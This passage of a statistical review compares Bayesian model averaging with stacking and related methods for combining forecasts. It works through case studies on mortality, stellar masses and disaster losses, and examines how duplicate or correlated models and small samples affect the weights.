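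BMA would have performed no better than selection here. If we treat the cumulative scores as log marginal likelihoods and give the models equal prior probabilities, the best model's 19-nat lead gives the runner-up a posterior probability of about six in a billion.

Choosing the weights using data from the whole period inflates the pool's score. But a two-model pool has only one free weight, and fitting one parameter typically adds about one nat to a total log score. Picking the best of the 15 possible pairs adds a little more. These effects cannot account for 37 nats, though this doesn't show whether a forecaster could have found good weights in real time. None of the six models looks adequate alone, since a true model's weight would have tended to one.

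Durham found larger gains with more varied candidates. The models drew on daily returns, intraday returns and option prices for information about volatility. The optimal pool gave substantial weight to models using each source, and its prediction probabilities were up to 5.29% higher than those of conventional models, or about 0.05 nats a day. The 5.29% figure is the largest difference, so the gain over the best conventional model may be smaller.

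### Mortality in four countries

Barigou, Goffard and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian model averaging for mortality forecasting using leave-future-out validation*, used five standard models to forecast male death rates at ages 50 to 90 in France, the UK, the USA and Japan. The Lee–Carter model gives each age its own average death rate and its own sensitivity to a shared trend. The Renshaw–Haberman model adds an effect for year of birth. The age–period–cohort (APC) model also includes this effect but assumes that all ages follow the trend equally. The Cairns–Blake–Dowd model describes each year by a level and a slope across ages, and its variant M6 adds the birth-year effect.

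The data ran from 1979 to 2018, with the last ten years held out for testing. For BMA, Barigou and colleagues computed marginal likelihoods from the first 30 years. For stacking, they fitted the models to the first 20 years and chose the weights that best predicted deaths in the following ten. They scored the forecasts by log score and by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between the forecast's cumulative distribution and the outcome, so lower is better. The log scores below have the opposite sign to theirs, so higher is better. These scores are positive because death rates are small numbers and their densities exceed one.

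| Country | BMA's choice (weight 1) | Stacking weights | Log score: BMA | Log score: stacking | CRPS × 1,000: BMA | CRPS × 1,000: stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Renshaw–Haberman | Renshaw–Haberman 0.75, APC 0.16, Lee–Carter 0.09 | 4.585 | 4.748 | 0.988 | 0.848 |
| UK | M6 | M6 0.70, Renshaw–Haberman 0.30 | 5.275 | 5.006 | 2.109 | 1.965 |
| USA | Renshaw–Haberman | Renshaw–Haberman 0.71, APC 0.29 | 3.815 | 3.956 | 1.793 | 1.441 |
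| Japan | Renshaw–Haberman | APC 0.46, Lee–Carter 0.37, Renshaw–Haberman 0.17 | 5.166 | 4.972 | 1.084 | 1.430 |

Stacking had a better log score than BMA in France and the USA but a worse one in the UK and Japan. The differences were larger where BMA did better, so BMA was about 0.04 nats ahead on average. Stacking had a better CRPS everywhere except Japan. Its mean absolute error in predicted deaths was also lower in Japan, and clearly lower in France and the USA. BMA's wider intervals covered the observed probabilities of surviving from age 50 to 90 slightly better. Barigou and colleagues recommend stacking for forecasting, and most of their measures support that, but the log score, which stacking is designed to maximise, favours BMA on average.

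Stacking did less well against single models. In France, the APC model had a log score of 5.402, 0.65 nats better than the stacked forecast, which gave APC a weight of only 0.16. M6 beat stacking by 0.27 in the UK, and Lee–Carter beat it by 0.30 in Japan. No model was best everywhere, and BMA picked the best one only in the UK. Barigou and colleagues say that stacking tended to rank among the top three, and see it as partial protection against choosing a bad model.

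The study uses 410 death rates from each of four countries, but the rates come from a single decade and tend to move together, so the evidence is closer to four independent observations than to 1,640.

Barigou and colleagues also ran simulations based on Belgian data, with 80 artificial data sets in each of two designs. They fitted the models to 20 to 50 years of data and again tested them on ten years. In the first design, the APC model generated the data and was one of the candidates. Stacking consistently selected it. BMA favoured M6 with only 20 years of data and the APC model with longer histories, so stacking predicted slightly better overall. In the second design, the deaths were an average of draws from two other models, so none of the candidates was the true model. BMA mostly favoured M6, while stacking gave nearly all the weight to the APC model, which had the smallest prediction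 error. Stacking did well here because it selected a good model, and mixing added nothing. Pseudo-BMA also selected the APC model.

### Masses and radii of stars

*Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (Lamirel, Moya and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of comparison that Bakka and co-authors wanted. Lamirel and colleagues predicted the masses and radii of stars from temperature, surface gravity, metal content and luminosity. They used 488 stars with well-measured values and held out a fifth of them (about 98) for testing. They used hierarchical stacking to combine three models, a sum of regression trees, a Gaussian process and a neural network, with weights that varied with the type of star.

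| Forecast | Mean log score, mass | Mean log score, radius |
|---|---|---|
| Regression trees | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian process | 1.21 | 1.52 |
| Neural network | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Hierarchical stacking | 1.25 | 1.51 |

For mass, the stacked forecast beat the Gaussian process in log score by 0.034 nats per star, which corresponds to a predictive density about 3.5% higher. The standard error was 0.024, so the lead could easily be chance. On the CRPS, stacking tied with the neural network. Lamirel and colleagues found the gain in log score again when they refitted everything without luminosity, but they used the same test stars, so this is not independent confirmation. The comparison somewhat disadvantages stacking, because they used the test results to identify the best single model.

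Stacking did not improve the predictions of radius. Lamirel and colleagues attribute this to the simpler relation between radius and the inputs, which left few differences between the models for stacking to use. For mass, stacking gave the neural network more weight where training stars were scarce, such as among cool stars, and the Gaussian process more weight where the relation was smooth.

These three models are all flexible and at least two fit well, so they were a much better set of candidates than the 15 one-variable regressions and left stacking less to improve. Stacking did not improve calibration either. Its 68% intervals contained 85% of the test masses, and the three models' own intervals were too wide by about the same amount. The study did not include BMA or stacking with fixed weights, so it cannot show whether letting the weights vary was worth the extra effort.

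### Losses from hurricanes, floods and wildfires

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, found practically no difference between BMA and stacking. They studied a system in which a language model reads a description of a forecasting problem and writes many small statistical models as programs. The system fits each program to the data and averages the results by BMA. Stacking seems well suited to this setting because there is no reason to expect the true model to be among the programs.

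The three tasks were to predict the expected annual losses of US counties from hurricanes, inland flooding and wildfire. For each task, the language model wrote 250 programs. Bhide and colleagues removed duplicates and programs that failed to run, fitted the rest to 20 counties and tested the forecasts on 10 others.

| Task | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Held-out log score: BMA | Held-out log score: stacking |
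|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

As expected from theory, BMA concentrated its weight on one program in every task, while stacking spread its weight over two or three. Their forecasts were about equally good. BMA was ahead by 0.016 nats for hurricanes, stacking by 0.025 nats for wildfire, and the flood scores agreed to three decimal places.

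Bhide and colleagues modified stacking by adding a penalty for moving away from the BMA weights and replacing the LOO densities with a lower bound that is easier to compute. The penalty cannot explain the null result for hurricanes, because there stacking gave practically no weight to the program that BMA had chosen and relied on different ones. The two methods' scores still differed by less than 0.02, so several programs must have been about equally good on the test counties.

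For floods and wildfire, the scores suggest that no good program had received any weight. Even if −370 is the total for all ten counties, the average is −37 per county. With losses measured in millions of dollars, a normal forecast centred on the actual loss with a standard deviation of a billion dollars would score about −7.8. The forecasts therefore gave the actual losses almost no probability. A mixture can give a loss more probability only if at least one of its members does, and 20 counties may contain too few extreme losses to identify such a member. With only ten test counties, the study could not have detected a small advantage for either method.

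Bhide and colleagues regard the more even weights as an improvement in themselves, because they leave room for uncertainty about which program is best. They acknowledge that their experiments do not show that the weights measure that uncertainty correctly. The flood result gives reason to doubt that they do, because stacking moved 41% of the weight to a second program without changing the score in the third decimal place. This suggests that the two programs made nearly the same forecasts. The duplicate check compared only the programs' code, so it would have missed two programs that expressed the same model in different ways.

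## Duplicate and highly correlated models

Lists of candidate models often contain repeats. Two research groups may submit the same model under different names, and a large set of regressions usually includes many that make nearly the same forecasts. BMA treats every entry as a separate hypothesis with its own prior probability, so repeats change its forecast. Repeats don't change the best mixture under stacking, but the way weight is divided among the copies becomes arbitrary.

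### Exact copies under BMA

Suppose a forecaster lists N(3,1) once and N(4,1) m times, with equal prior probabilities for all entries. Every copy of N(4,1) has the same marginal likelihood, so listing it m times multiplies its total odds by m:

$$\frac{p(\text{any copy of } N(4,1)\mid y)}{p(N(3,1)\mid y)} = m\,e^{-n(3.5-\bar y)} .$$

For 15 observations with a mean of 3.4 and a variance of 1, this gives:

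| Copies of N(4,1) | BMA weight on N(4,1) | BMA's KL divergence from N(3.4,1), nats | Pseudo-BMA+ weight on N(4,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.027 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.011 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.045 | 0.58 |

Pseudo-BMA+ weights move less because the bootstrap has already pulled them towards the middle, but they depend on the number of copies too.

Three copies of N(4,1) improve the BMA forecast in this sample only by luck, because they give it a weight of 0.40, close to the best possible weight of 0.38. If the forecaster had listed N(3,1) three times instead, the weight on N(4,1) would have been 0.07. The number of copies depends on how someone compiled the list and carries no information about the outcome. Averaged over repeated samples of 15 observations, BMA's loss rises from about 0.07 nats with one copy to 0.08 with three and 0.09 with ten.

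Yao and colleagues tested the effect of duplicates with their eight candidates, N(1,1) to N(8,1). They kept the sample size at 15 and added more and more copies of N(4,1). BMA's average log score fell as it gave N(4,1) more weight, while stacking's score hardly changed.

A few copies matter less as data accumulate. Each observation favors N(3,1) over N(4,1) by 0.1 nats on average, so ten copies of N(4,1), which add log 10, or 2.3 nats, to its log odds, offset about 23 observations. After 50 observations with a mean of 3.4, the forecaster would need 148 copies to bring the odds back to even. But a list containing every subset of the predictors can have very many redundant models.

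In a real-data example from Stan's documentation, four regressions predict the energy content of milk in 17 primate species. The best one uses body mass and the share of the brain that is neocortex. It gets a weight of 0.96 when weights are based on WAIC, an information criterion that approximates the LOO log score. Listing the regression with no predictors ten times instead of once reduces that weight to 0.847, while the best model's stacking weight stays at about 0.99.

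Selecting the single entry with the highest posterior probability avoids the problem because it compares entries one at a time. With ten copies of N(4,1) in the running example, N(3,1) has a weight of 0.31 and each copy has 0.07. The forecaster would still select N(3,1), even though the copies together have most of the probability.

### Dilution priors

A defender of BMA can reply that the problem here is the prior rather than Bayes' theorem. Giving eleven entries equal prior probability when ten of them are N(4,1) amounts to believing that N(4,1) is ten times as likely as N(3,1). A forecaster who does not believe this can split a prior probability of one half among the ten copies, which returns their total weight at n = 15 to 0.18.

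Edward George named priors that do this "dilution priors". George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, considers regressions with p possible predictors. X₁ is uncorrelated with the rest, and X₂ to X_p are nearly identical to one another. Any selection from X₂ to X_p then has about the same effect as including just one of them, so the 2^p regressions collapse into four groups. With ten predictors, three possible priors divide the probability as follows:

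| Predictors in the regression | Number of regressions | Uniform prior | Dilution prior | Collinearity prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| X₁ only | 1 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| One or more of X₂ to X₁₀ | 511 | 0.499 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| X₁ and one or more of X₂ to X₁₀ | 511 | 0.499 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

If the outcome depends only on X₁, the uniform prior gives the correct regression prior odds of 1 to 511 against each of the larger groups, a log-odds disadvantage of 6.2 nats. Adding more near-copies of X₂ can make the correct regression's prior probability arbitrarily small. George's preferred prior gives each group a probability of one quarter, however many near-copies there are.

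In this extreme case the analyst can see the four groups, but in general someone has to define which models are alike. George suggests three constructions.

The first approach generates imaginary data that are pure noise, finds the subset of predictors of a given size that fits them best, and repeats this many times. A subset's prior probability is proportional to how often it fits best. Near-identical subsets split these best fits between them, which produces the dilution. The calculation requires a lot of computation when there are many predictors, because every subset has to be compared, and the analyst also needs a prior on the number of predictors.

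The second multiplies each regression's prior probability by the determinant of its predictors' correlation matrix, which is 1 when the predictors are uncorrelated and approaches 0 as they become redundant. This takes little computation, but it penalises only redundancy within a regression. In the example, a regression on X₂ alone and another on X₃ alone both avoid the penalty, though they make the same forecasts. The last column of the table shows the result when X₂ to X₁₀ are identical. Nine regressions in each of the larger groups keep a nonzero prior probability, so the regression on X₁ alone gets 0.05 instead of 0.25.

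George's third construction works for any kind of model. It makes each model's prior probability proportional to the sum of its distances from all the others. Three equally distant models get 1/3 each. If the third becomes identical to the second, the first gets 1/2 and the two duplicates get 1/4 each, as they should.

With more copies, though, the distance rule does not fully correct for them. Suppose A, B and C are equally distant from one another and C appears m times. Together, the copies of C get 2m/(4m + 2) of the prior probability, which is 1/3 for one copy, 0.48 for ten and approaches 1/2 as m grows. Ten copies would get 0.83 under a uniform prior, so the rule removes most of the excess.

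Other versions require more explicit knowledge. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) sorts predictors into clusters and uses the clusters to set the probability of adding each further variable to a regression. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, Durlauf and colleagues used priors that treat economic theories, instead of individual regressions, as equally likely. An economist may know which variables belong to which theory, but a forecaster who receives densities from other institutions without their data or code may not know enough to construct any such prior.

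Dilution also has side effects. George advises against it for comparing two models, because their relative support should not depend on whether a third is considered. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) describes a similar problem with a selection rule that keeps each predictor whose posterior inclusion probability exceeds one half. With equal prior model probabilities, enough copies of a predictor guarantee that it is selected. A prior that spreads a fixed probability over the copies instead puts that predictor at a disadvantage.

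*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* describes an application in which Moser and Hofmarcher compared a uniform prior, a dilution prior based on George's first construction, and a "heredity" prior, which restricts interactions between predictors. Forecasts under the three priors were about equally good by both log score and CRPS, but the probabilities that particular predictors belonged in the model were very different.

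### Exact copies under stacking

Stacking needs no such prior. Extra copies of N(4,1) create no new mixtures, because a single copy can take their combined weight, so the best available score stays the same. With unlimited data, N(4,1) gets a total weight of 0.38 whether it appears once or a hundred times.

The 0.38 can be divided among the copies in any way without changing the combined forecast. Because the logarithm is strictly concave, all the best sets of weights give the same density to every held-out observation. If the models are exact copies, these weights also give the same density to every future outcome.

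The search method determines how the copies share their weight. The EM algorithm multiplies each model's weight by the average ratio of the model's density to the mixture's density. This ratio is the same for all copies, so they keep their starting proportions, and copies that start with equal weights end with equal weights. In the milk example, each of the ten copies of the regression without predictors ended up with a weight of 0.001, for a total of about 0.01, the same as one copy had before.

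Two different models can also agree at every observation. Suppose two models of sales agree for all prices charged so far, but one predicts that demand will collapse at higher prices. Their held-out densities are the same, so stacking cannot determine how to split the weight between them, and the forecast for a higher price will depend on an arbitrary split. Concavity makes the mixture's densities unique only at the observations used to find the weights.

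Stacking and selection by LOO score are both unaffected by exact copies of a model. Yao calls this a unique feature of stacking, which is true among the averaging methods in Yao's comparison. Yao's stronger point is that BMA and weights based on information criteria can perform disastrously when the list contains many similar weak models. Each may have little weight, but their total weight can be large.

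### How the number of copies can affect stacking again

Fitted stacking weights vary between samples, so forecasters often stabilise them by pulling them towards a default. This default usually depends on the number of entries in the model list.

Equal weights are the simplest default. An equal pool of N(3,1) and N(4,1) loses 0.016 nats relative to the true N(3.4,1). Listing N(4,1) three times gives it three quarters of the weight and raises the loss to 0.060, and listing it ten times raises it to 0.122. These losses are larger than BMA's in the first table and do not shrink with more data.

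A prior on the weights is a milder default. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution with the same parameter α for every entry. At α = 1 it treats every set of weights as equally likely. If one of two models appears m times, its total share s has the prior

$$s \sim \mathrm{Beta}(m\alpha,\ \alpha), \qquad \mathrm{E}(s)=\frac{m}{m+1}.$$

The prior gives every entry on the list the same mean weight, so a model that appears twice on a list of three has a mean prior share of 2/3, instead of the 1/2 it would have if listed once. Changing α changes how concentrated the prior is but not this mean. Yao and colleagues mention a Dirichlet prior whose parameter shrinks as the list grows, which encourages zero weights. That prior also gives every entry the same mean weight, so a duplicated model still has a larger expected share.

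For a typical sample of 15 observations from N(3.4,1), averaging the stacking weights over their posterior with α = 1 gives N(4,1) a share of about 0.43. That share rises to 0.55 if the model is listed twice and 0.63 if it is listed three times. With 500 observations, three copies raise the share by only about 0.015. Giving each of the m copies a parameter of α/m corrects this, because their total share then has the same prior as a single entry's.

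Hierarchical stacking has the same weakness. It computes the weights from one number per model, and equal numbers give equal weights. A prior that pulls these numbers together therefore increases the combined weight of a duplicated model's copies.

A third default is the set of BMA weights. The objective that Bhide and colleagues maximised includes a penalty equal to a constant times the KL divergence between the BMA weights and the stacking weights. Suppose the copies of one model have total BMA weight B and total stacking weight W, and everything else on the list is a second model. When the copies divide W as BMA does, which makes the penalty as small as possible, the divergence is

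$$B\log\frac{B}{W}+(1-B)\log\frac{1-B}{1-W}.$$

The penalty is zero when W = B. With 15 observations averaging 3.4, it pulls the weight on N(4,1) towards 0.18 if that model appears once and towards 0.69 if it appears ten times. A dilution prior would remove this dependence on the number of copies, but the forecaster would still need to know which models are alike.

### Similar models and unstable weights

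Most redundant models are close to another model in the list rather than identical to it. Suppose the forecaster adds N(2.9,1) to the list that contains N(3,1) and N(4,1). N(2.9,1) is a better model than N(4,1), since its KL divergence from the true distribution, N(3.4,1), is 0.125 nats, compared with 0.180 for N(4,1). Yet with unlimited data, stacking gives N(2.9,1) no weight and leaves the weight of N(4,1) at 0.38. This is because N(2.9,1) does well on nearly the same outcomes as N(3,1), which is slightly better overall. The average ratio of N(2.9,1)'s density to the mixture's is 0.99, just below the 1 required for a positive weight.

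A weight of zero therefore does not mean a model is bad. If the forecaster removed N(3,1), N(2.9,1) would get more than half the weight, and the best mixture's log score would fall by only about 0.006 nats per forecast.

In a finite sample, the choice between N(3,1) and N(2.9,1) can easily go the other way. Let c measure how sharply the average score curves when weight moves from model 1 to model 2:

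$$c=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{p_{i1}-p_{i2}}{m_i(w)}\right)^2 ,$$

where m_i(w) is the mixture's density at observation i. The value of c at the best mixture is about 0.71 for N(3,1) and N(4,1), but only 0.009 for N(3,1) and N(2.9,1). The objective is about 80 times flatter in the second case. Over 50 observations, moving all the weight of N(3,1) to N(2.9,1) lowers the total score by an average of 0.4 nats, with a standard deviation across samples of also about 0.4. A new sample can therefore reverse the two weights, although the forecasts stay almost the same.

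Correlated models cause more trouble when stacking combines point forecasts without constraints. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.95. The weights that sum to one and minimise the squared error are 1.88 and −0.88, because subtracting the worse forecast cancels some of the error the two share. If the correlation is 0.90 instead, the weights are 1.29 and −0.29. A small error in the estimated correlation can therefore change the weights greatly.

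Requiring non-negative weights gives weights of 1 and 0 in both cases. This is more stable but prevents the combination from cancelling shared errors. Yao and colleagues say that multicollinearity is not a concern when combining densities, except in degenerate cases. That is right about the forecast, since the weights must lie between 0 and 1, but individual weights can still vary widely within that range.

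### Experiments with correlated predictors

Yao and colleagues also varied the correlation between the predictors from −0.3 to 0.9 in the simulation that compared three one-predictor regressions with a fitted mixture. Stacking and Pseudo-BMA+ performed better than the other methods at moderate sample sizes, and high correlations did not worsen the performance of either.

The test is less severe than the range of correlations suggests, because the candidates improve as their predictors become more correlated. With uncorrelated predictors, a regression on one of them leaves an average error variance of 3, of which 1 is unavoidable noise. At a correlation of 0.9, one predictor carries most of the information in the other two, and the average error variance is 1.38, so poorly chosen weights harm the forecast less. The experiment also had only three candidates, so it could not show what happens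 when the candidates are dozens of similar models and one different one.

Yao and colleagues presented the result as a response to Clarke's *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking* (2003). They report that Clarke argued that the effect of stacking point forecasts depends only on the space the models span, meaning the set of all their weighted sums, and therefore recommended "independent" models. Le and Clarke (2016) also show that the stacking error depends only on this span, and they propose generating new models from bootstrap samples of the data to fill it. For densities, the relevant set is smaller because the weights must be non-negative and sum to one. In both cases, a model that the others can already reproduce adds nothing.

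The simulation suggests that a redundant model does little harm once it is on the list. This is compatible with Clarke's advice, which rests on the argument that such a model adds little. Since every extra model takes time to fit and check, a forecaster with limited time should prefer candidates that make different forecasts.

Stacked forecasts can still be biased when the models differ. If each regression uses only one of several uncorrelated predictors, a mixture averages their effects when it should add them. Merlise Clyde warned that this bias could grow with the number of predictors. With 15 equally important predictors, the mean of the stacked forecast includes only a fifteenth of each effect. Yao advises choosing models that differ but that each fit the data as well as possible.

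### Two competing explanations of Senate votes

The stacking paper also includes a real example of correlated predictors, with 94 observations from US Senate elections between 1988 and 1992. Political scientists disagree about how voters use ideology. Under the proximity theory, voters prefer the candidate whose position is closest to their own. Under the directional theory, they prefer a candidate on their side of the neutral point, and more strongly if that candidate is more extreme. The data include a measure of the Democratic candidate's advantage under each theory, and the two measures are highly correlated.

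Montgomery and Nyhan had averaged the 48 regressions that can be formed from six predictors, never including both measures together. Yao and colleagues used three methods to combine these regressions and compared the results with a regression on all six predictors. One version of the data used the average voter's view of where the candidates stood, and the other used each voter's own view. The table gives the estimated coefficients, with standard errors in brackets.

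| Method | Proximity, average view | Proximity, own view | Directional, average view | Directional, own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six predictors | −3.05 (1.32) | −2.01 (1.06) | 7.95 (2.85) | 4.18 (1.36) |
| BMA | −0.22 (0.95) | 0.75 (0.68) | 3.58 (2.02) | 2.36 (0.84) |
| Pseudo-BMA+ | −0.02 (0.08) | 0.04 (0.24) | 1.60 (4.91) | 1.78 (1.22) |
| Stacking | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 2.56 (2.32) | 1.93 (1.16) |

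When a regression includes both measures, the proximity coefficient is negative, which would mean that candidates lose votes by being closer to the voters. Highly correlated predictors often produce such results, because the regression estimates each effect from the few cases where they differ. The averaged coefficients look more sensible, partly because Montgomery and Nyhan had excluded every regression with both measures.

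Stacking put almost no weight on any regression that included proximity, because adding these regressions to those with the directional measure did not improve the held-out score. Neither the weights nor the standard error of 0.00 establishes that proximity has no effect on votes. The weights could look much the same if both theories were partly true and the measures were correlated. Yao and colleagues consider stacking and Pseudo-BMA+ more reliable than BMA for competing variables like these, but they base this on their earlier arguments and do not test it on new elections.

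### Reading weights as importance

Clyde noted that non-unique weights are a problem for interpreting the weights as measures of importance, but not for prediction.

Haakon Bakka and co-authors expected stacking to give arbitrary weights to their five spatial models of fish larvae, and suggested combining stacking with bootstrap intervals in some way. One option is to bootstrap the observations, recompute the weights each time, and compare the resulting densities. If the five models agree closely, the densities will hardly change even though the weights do. If the models disagree where data are sparse, the forecasts there will change too, and the forecaster should report that uncertainty.

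Even unique weights can be misleading. BMA gives its largest weight to the most probable model on the list, assuming that one of them is true. Yao warns that the largest stacking weight need not belong to the best single model. Suppose model 1 gives a density of 1 to 80% of the held-out observations and 0.001 to the rest, while model 2 gives 0.3 to all of them. Model 1 has an average log score of −1.38 and model 2 has −1.20, so a forecaster who must choose one should choose model 2. Stacking still gives model 1 a weight of 0.72, because a modest weight on model 2 is enough to prevent the worst losses. The mixture has an average log score of −0.67.

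A better measure of a model's importance is how much the mixture's score falls when we remove the model and recompute the weights. This measure also fails for duplicates unless we remove them together. If N(4,1) appears twice, removing either copy doesn't change the score, so both seem unimportant. Removing both raises the mixture's KL divergence from 0.011 to 0.080 nats.

### Shared errors when selecting one model

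In single-model selection, correlation between candidates reduces selection-induced bias, because luck that all the models share does not affect which one is selected.

Suppose K models are equally good and the errors in their LOO totals have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, with ρ not negative. We can write each error as a shared part plus a part of its own:

$$e_k=\sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_k\right),$$

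where Z and all the ε_k are independent standard normal variables. The shared part averages zero and is the same for every model, so the winner's expected overstatement is

$$\mathrm{E}\left(\max_k e_k\right)=\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\mathrm{E}\left(\max_k \varepsilon_k\right).$$

With ten models and σ = 3 nats, the overstatement is 4.6 nats if the errors are independent, 1.5 if their correlation is 0.9, 0.5 if it is 0.99, and zero if the models are exact copies.

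The relevant correlation is between errors in the models' scores, which can differ from the correlation between their predictors. When the data come from N(3.4,1), the log scores of N(3,1) and N(2.9,1) have a correlation of 0.995, but those of N(3,1) and N(4,1) have a correlation of only 0.35. A long list of similar models therefore poses less risk to selection than its length suggests. Ten thousand slight variants of one regression may offer fewer chances for a model to score best by luck than a few dozen unrelated models.

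### Modelling the dependence directly

Stacking accounts for dependence between models only through the mixture's score. Bayesian predictive synthesis treats the models' forecasts as evidence and models how the forecasts relate to the outcome and to one another. Kenichiro McAlinn and Mike West, who developed the method, and Knut Are Aastveit described it in the discussion of the stacking paper as a general framework that includes BMA and most linear pools as special cases.

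Let h_k be model k's predictive density and z_k an unobserved value drawn from it. The combined forecast is

$$p(y)=\int \alpha(y\mid z_1,\ldots,z_K)\prod_{k=1}^{K}h_k(z_k)\,dz_1\cdots dz_K .$$

The synthesis function α is the distribution the forecaster would assign to y after learning all the z values. If α sets y equal to one of the z values, chosen at random with probability w_k for model k, the result is a linear pool, as in stacking. α can also be a regression of y on the z values, which lets the forecaster correct a model's bias and subtract one forecast from another to cancel an error they share.

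A regression can also produce distributions that no mixture of the same densities can. Let z₃ and z₄ be independent draws from N(3,1) and N(4,1), and let α be a normal distribution with mean 0.6z₃ + 0.4z₄ and variance 0.48. The combined forecast has mean 3.4 and variance 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.48 = 1, so it is N(3.4,1). The best mixture of the two densities loses 0.011 nats relative to N(3.4,1).

McAlinn, Aastveit and West cite a version by Johnson and West that uses mixture models for the synthesis function. They say it can improve forecasts and show the practical effect of dependence between models, which other methods largely ignore. They expect this to matter most when many predictive densities are strongly dependent. Their published applications are to economic time series, where the synthesis function can also change over time.

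The ambiguity about duplicates remains in predictive synthesis. If N(4,1) appears twice in the example above, coefficients of 0.2 and 0.2 with a variance of 0.56 give the same forecast as coefficients of 0.4 and 0 with a variance of 0.48. Only the sum of the two coefficients affects the mean, and the prior determines how that sum is split. A prior that centred every coefficient on 1/K would also make the result depend on the number of entries. The method needs an explicit model of how the forecasts relate to one another and to the outcome, which means estimating more than one weight per candidate. In their reply, Yao and colleagues accepted that predictive synthesis allows more flexible combinations but said that stacking is easier to compute for complicated models and to adapt to a particular loss. They left a direct comparison to future work.

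### Checks for redundant models

A forecaster can find most redundancy by comparing the held-out densities that stacking already uses. For each pair of models, let D be the largest absolute difference between their log densities at any held-out observation. Moving weight from one model to the other changes the mixture's log density at any of these observations by at most D. If D is 0.01 nats, moving weight between the two models changes the average held-out log score by at most 0.01 nats.

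Comparing densities finds models that are equivalent but written differently, which a comparison of computer code can miss. Two fits of the same model will rarely agree exactly because of simulation error, so the threshold should be a little above that error. The forecaster should also compare the models at the inputs to be used for forecasting, because models that agree on past data may differ there.

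Exact copies need only one entry. Near-copies can be averaged with equal weights into one candidate before BMA or stacking weights are computed. That candidate then gets one share of any prior or default weight. If two similar models disagree about an important but rare event, keeping them separate and reporting both forecasts is safer.

When several similar models remain on the list, their combined weight is more informative than their individual weights. If a comparison of densities confirmed that the two programs in Bhide and colleagues' flood example make the same forecasts, reporting them as one group with a weight of 1.00 would be clearer. Refitting the weights on bootstrap samples shows whether the group's total weight is stable, and removing the group shows how much the forecast depends on it.

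## Estimating weights from little data

Unlike equal weights, stacking weights must be estimated from the sample, and errors in these estimates lower the forecast's score. In small samples, this loss can exceed the gain expected from stacking.

### The cost of a free weight

Suppose there are K fixed densities, such as N(3,1) and N(4,1), and the best mixture w* gives positive weight to all of them. The weights sum to one, so only d = K − 1 of them are free. Write mᵢ for the mixture's density at observation i. The gradient of log mᵢ with respect to the free weights is a vector sᵢ with entries

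$$s_{ik}=\frac{p_{ik}-p_{iK}}{m_i(w^*)},\qquad k=1,\ldots,d .$$

Its expected value is zero, because w* is the maximum. Since mᵢ is linear in the weights, the matrix of second derivatives of log mᵢ is −sᵢsᵢᵀ. The matrix H = E(sᵢsᵢᵀ) is therefore both the variance of the gradient and the curvature of the expected score. The cost follows in three steps:

1. In a large sample, the error ŵ − w* is about H⁻¹ times the average gradient, so its variance is H⁻¹/n.
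2. Weights that miss the best ones by e lower the expected score by about ½eᵀHe.
3. Averaging this loss over samples gives

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(H\cdot\tfrac1n H^{-1}\right)=\frac{d}{2n}.$$

Estimating the weights raises the expected log loss by 1/(2n) nats per forecast for each free weight, the same increase as from estimating the mean of N(θ,1). For ordinary parameters, this figure usually requires the model to be true. For mixture weights it holds even if every candidate is wrong, because the mixture is linear in the weights, which makes H both the curvature of the expected log loss and the variance of its gradient. The figure also doesn't depend on how similar the models are. Similar models have noisier weights, but errors in those weights raise the loss less, and in large samples the two effects cancel.

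With enough data, a model that the best mixture clearly excludes gets zero weight in almost every sample and then adds no estimation error. So d is the number of models in the best mixture, minus one.

For data from N(3.4,1) and the candidates N(3,1) and N(4,1), the best mixture loses 0.011 nats relative to the truth, and stacking loses about 0.011 + 1/(2n):

| Observations | Equal weights | Stacking | Selection by LOO score |
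|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.061 | 0.118 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.113 |
| 50 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| 500 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.081 |

Stacking overtakes equal weights at roughly 100 observations. It overtakes the better single model, N(3,1), much sooner. That model loses 0.080 nats, so the formula gives a crossing at seven observations, but about ten is a safer figure because the approximation is poor in such small samples. The formula assumes that the estimated weight falls between 0 and 1. With ten observations, the weight has a standard deviation of about 0.37, and the unconstrained estimate would fall outside that range in about a fifth of samples.

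These are averages over samples. By the same approximation, stacking beats equal weights in half of samples with about 45 observations and in about two thirds of samples with 100, but it can lose by more than it wins by.

If the best weights would gain G nats per forecast over equal weights, estimating them improves on equal weights only when the number of observations n exceeds d/(2G), where d is the number of free weights. With ten models in the best mixture, d is 9, so a gain of 0.005 nats requires more than 900 observations.

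### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have long found that a simple average of forecasts often beats a combination with estimated weights. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Lee and Lee, 2025) reviews the evidence, most of which concerns point forecasts scored by squared error. Clemen and Winkler found that the simple average did well at combining four econometric models' forecasts of US output. Few methods beat the average for unemployment and growth in a European Central Bank survey of professional forecasters. Green and Armstrong reviewed 32 papers comparing simple and complex combinations and concluded that complexity usually reduced accuracy.

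*Forecasting with panel data* (2024) combines forecasts of house prices in US metropolitan areas. An equal-weighted combination had the lowest average squared error, though only marginally lower than with estimated weights, and it was not the worst method in any area.

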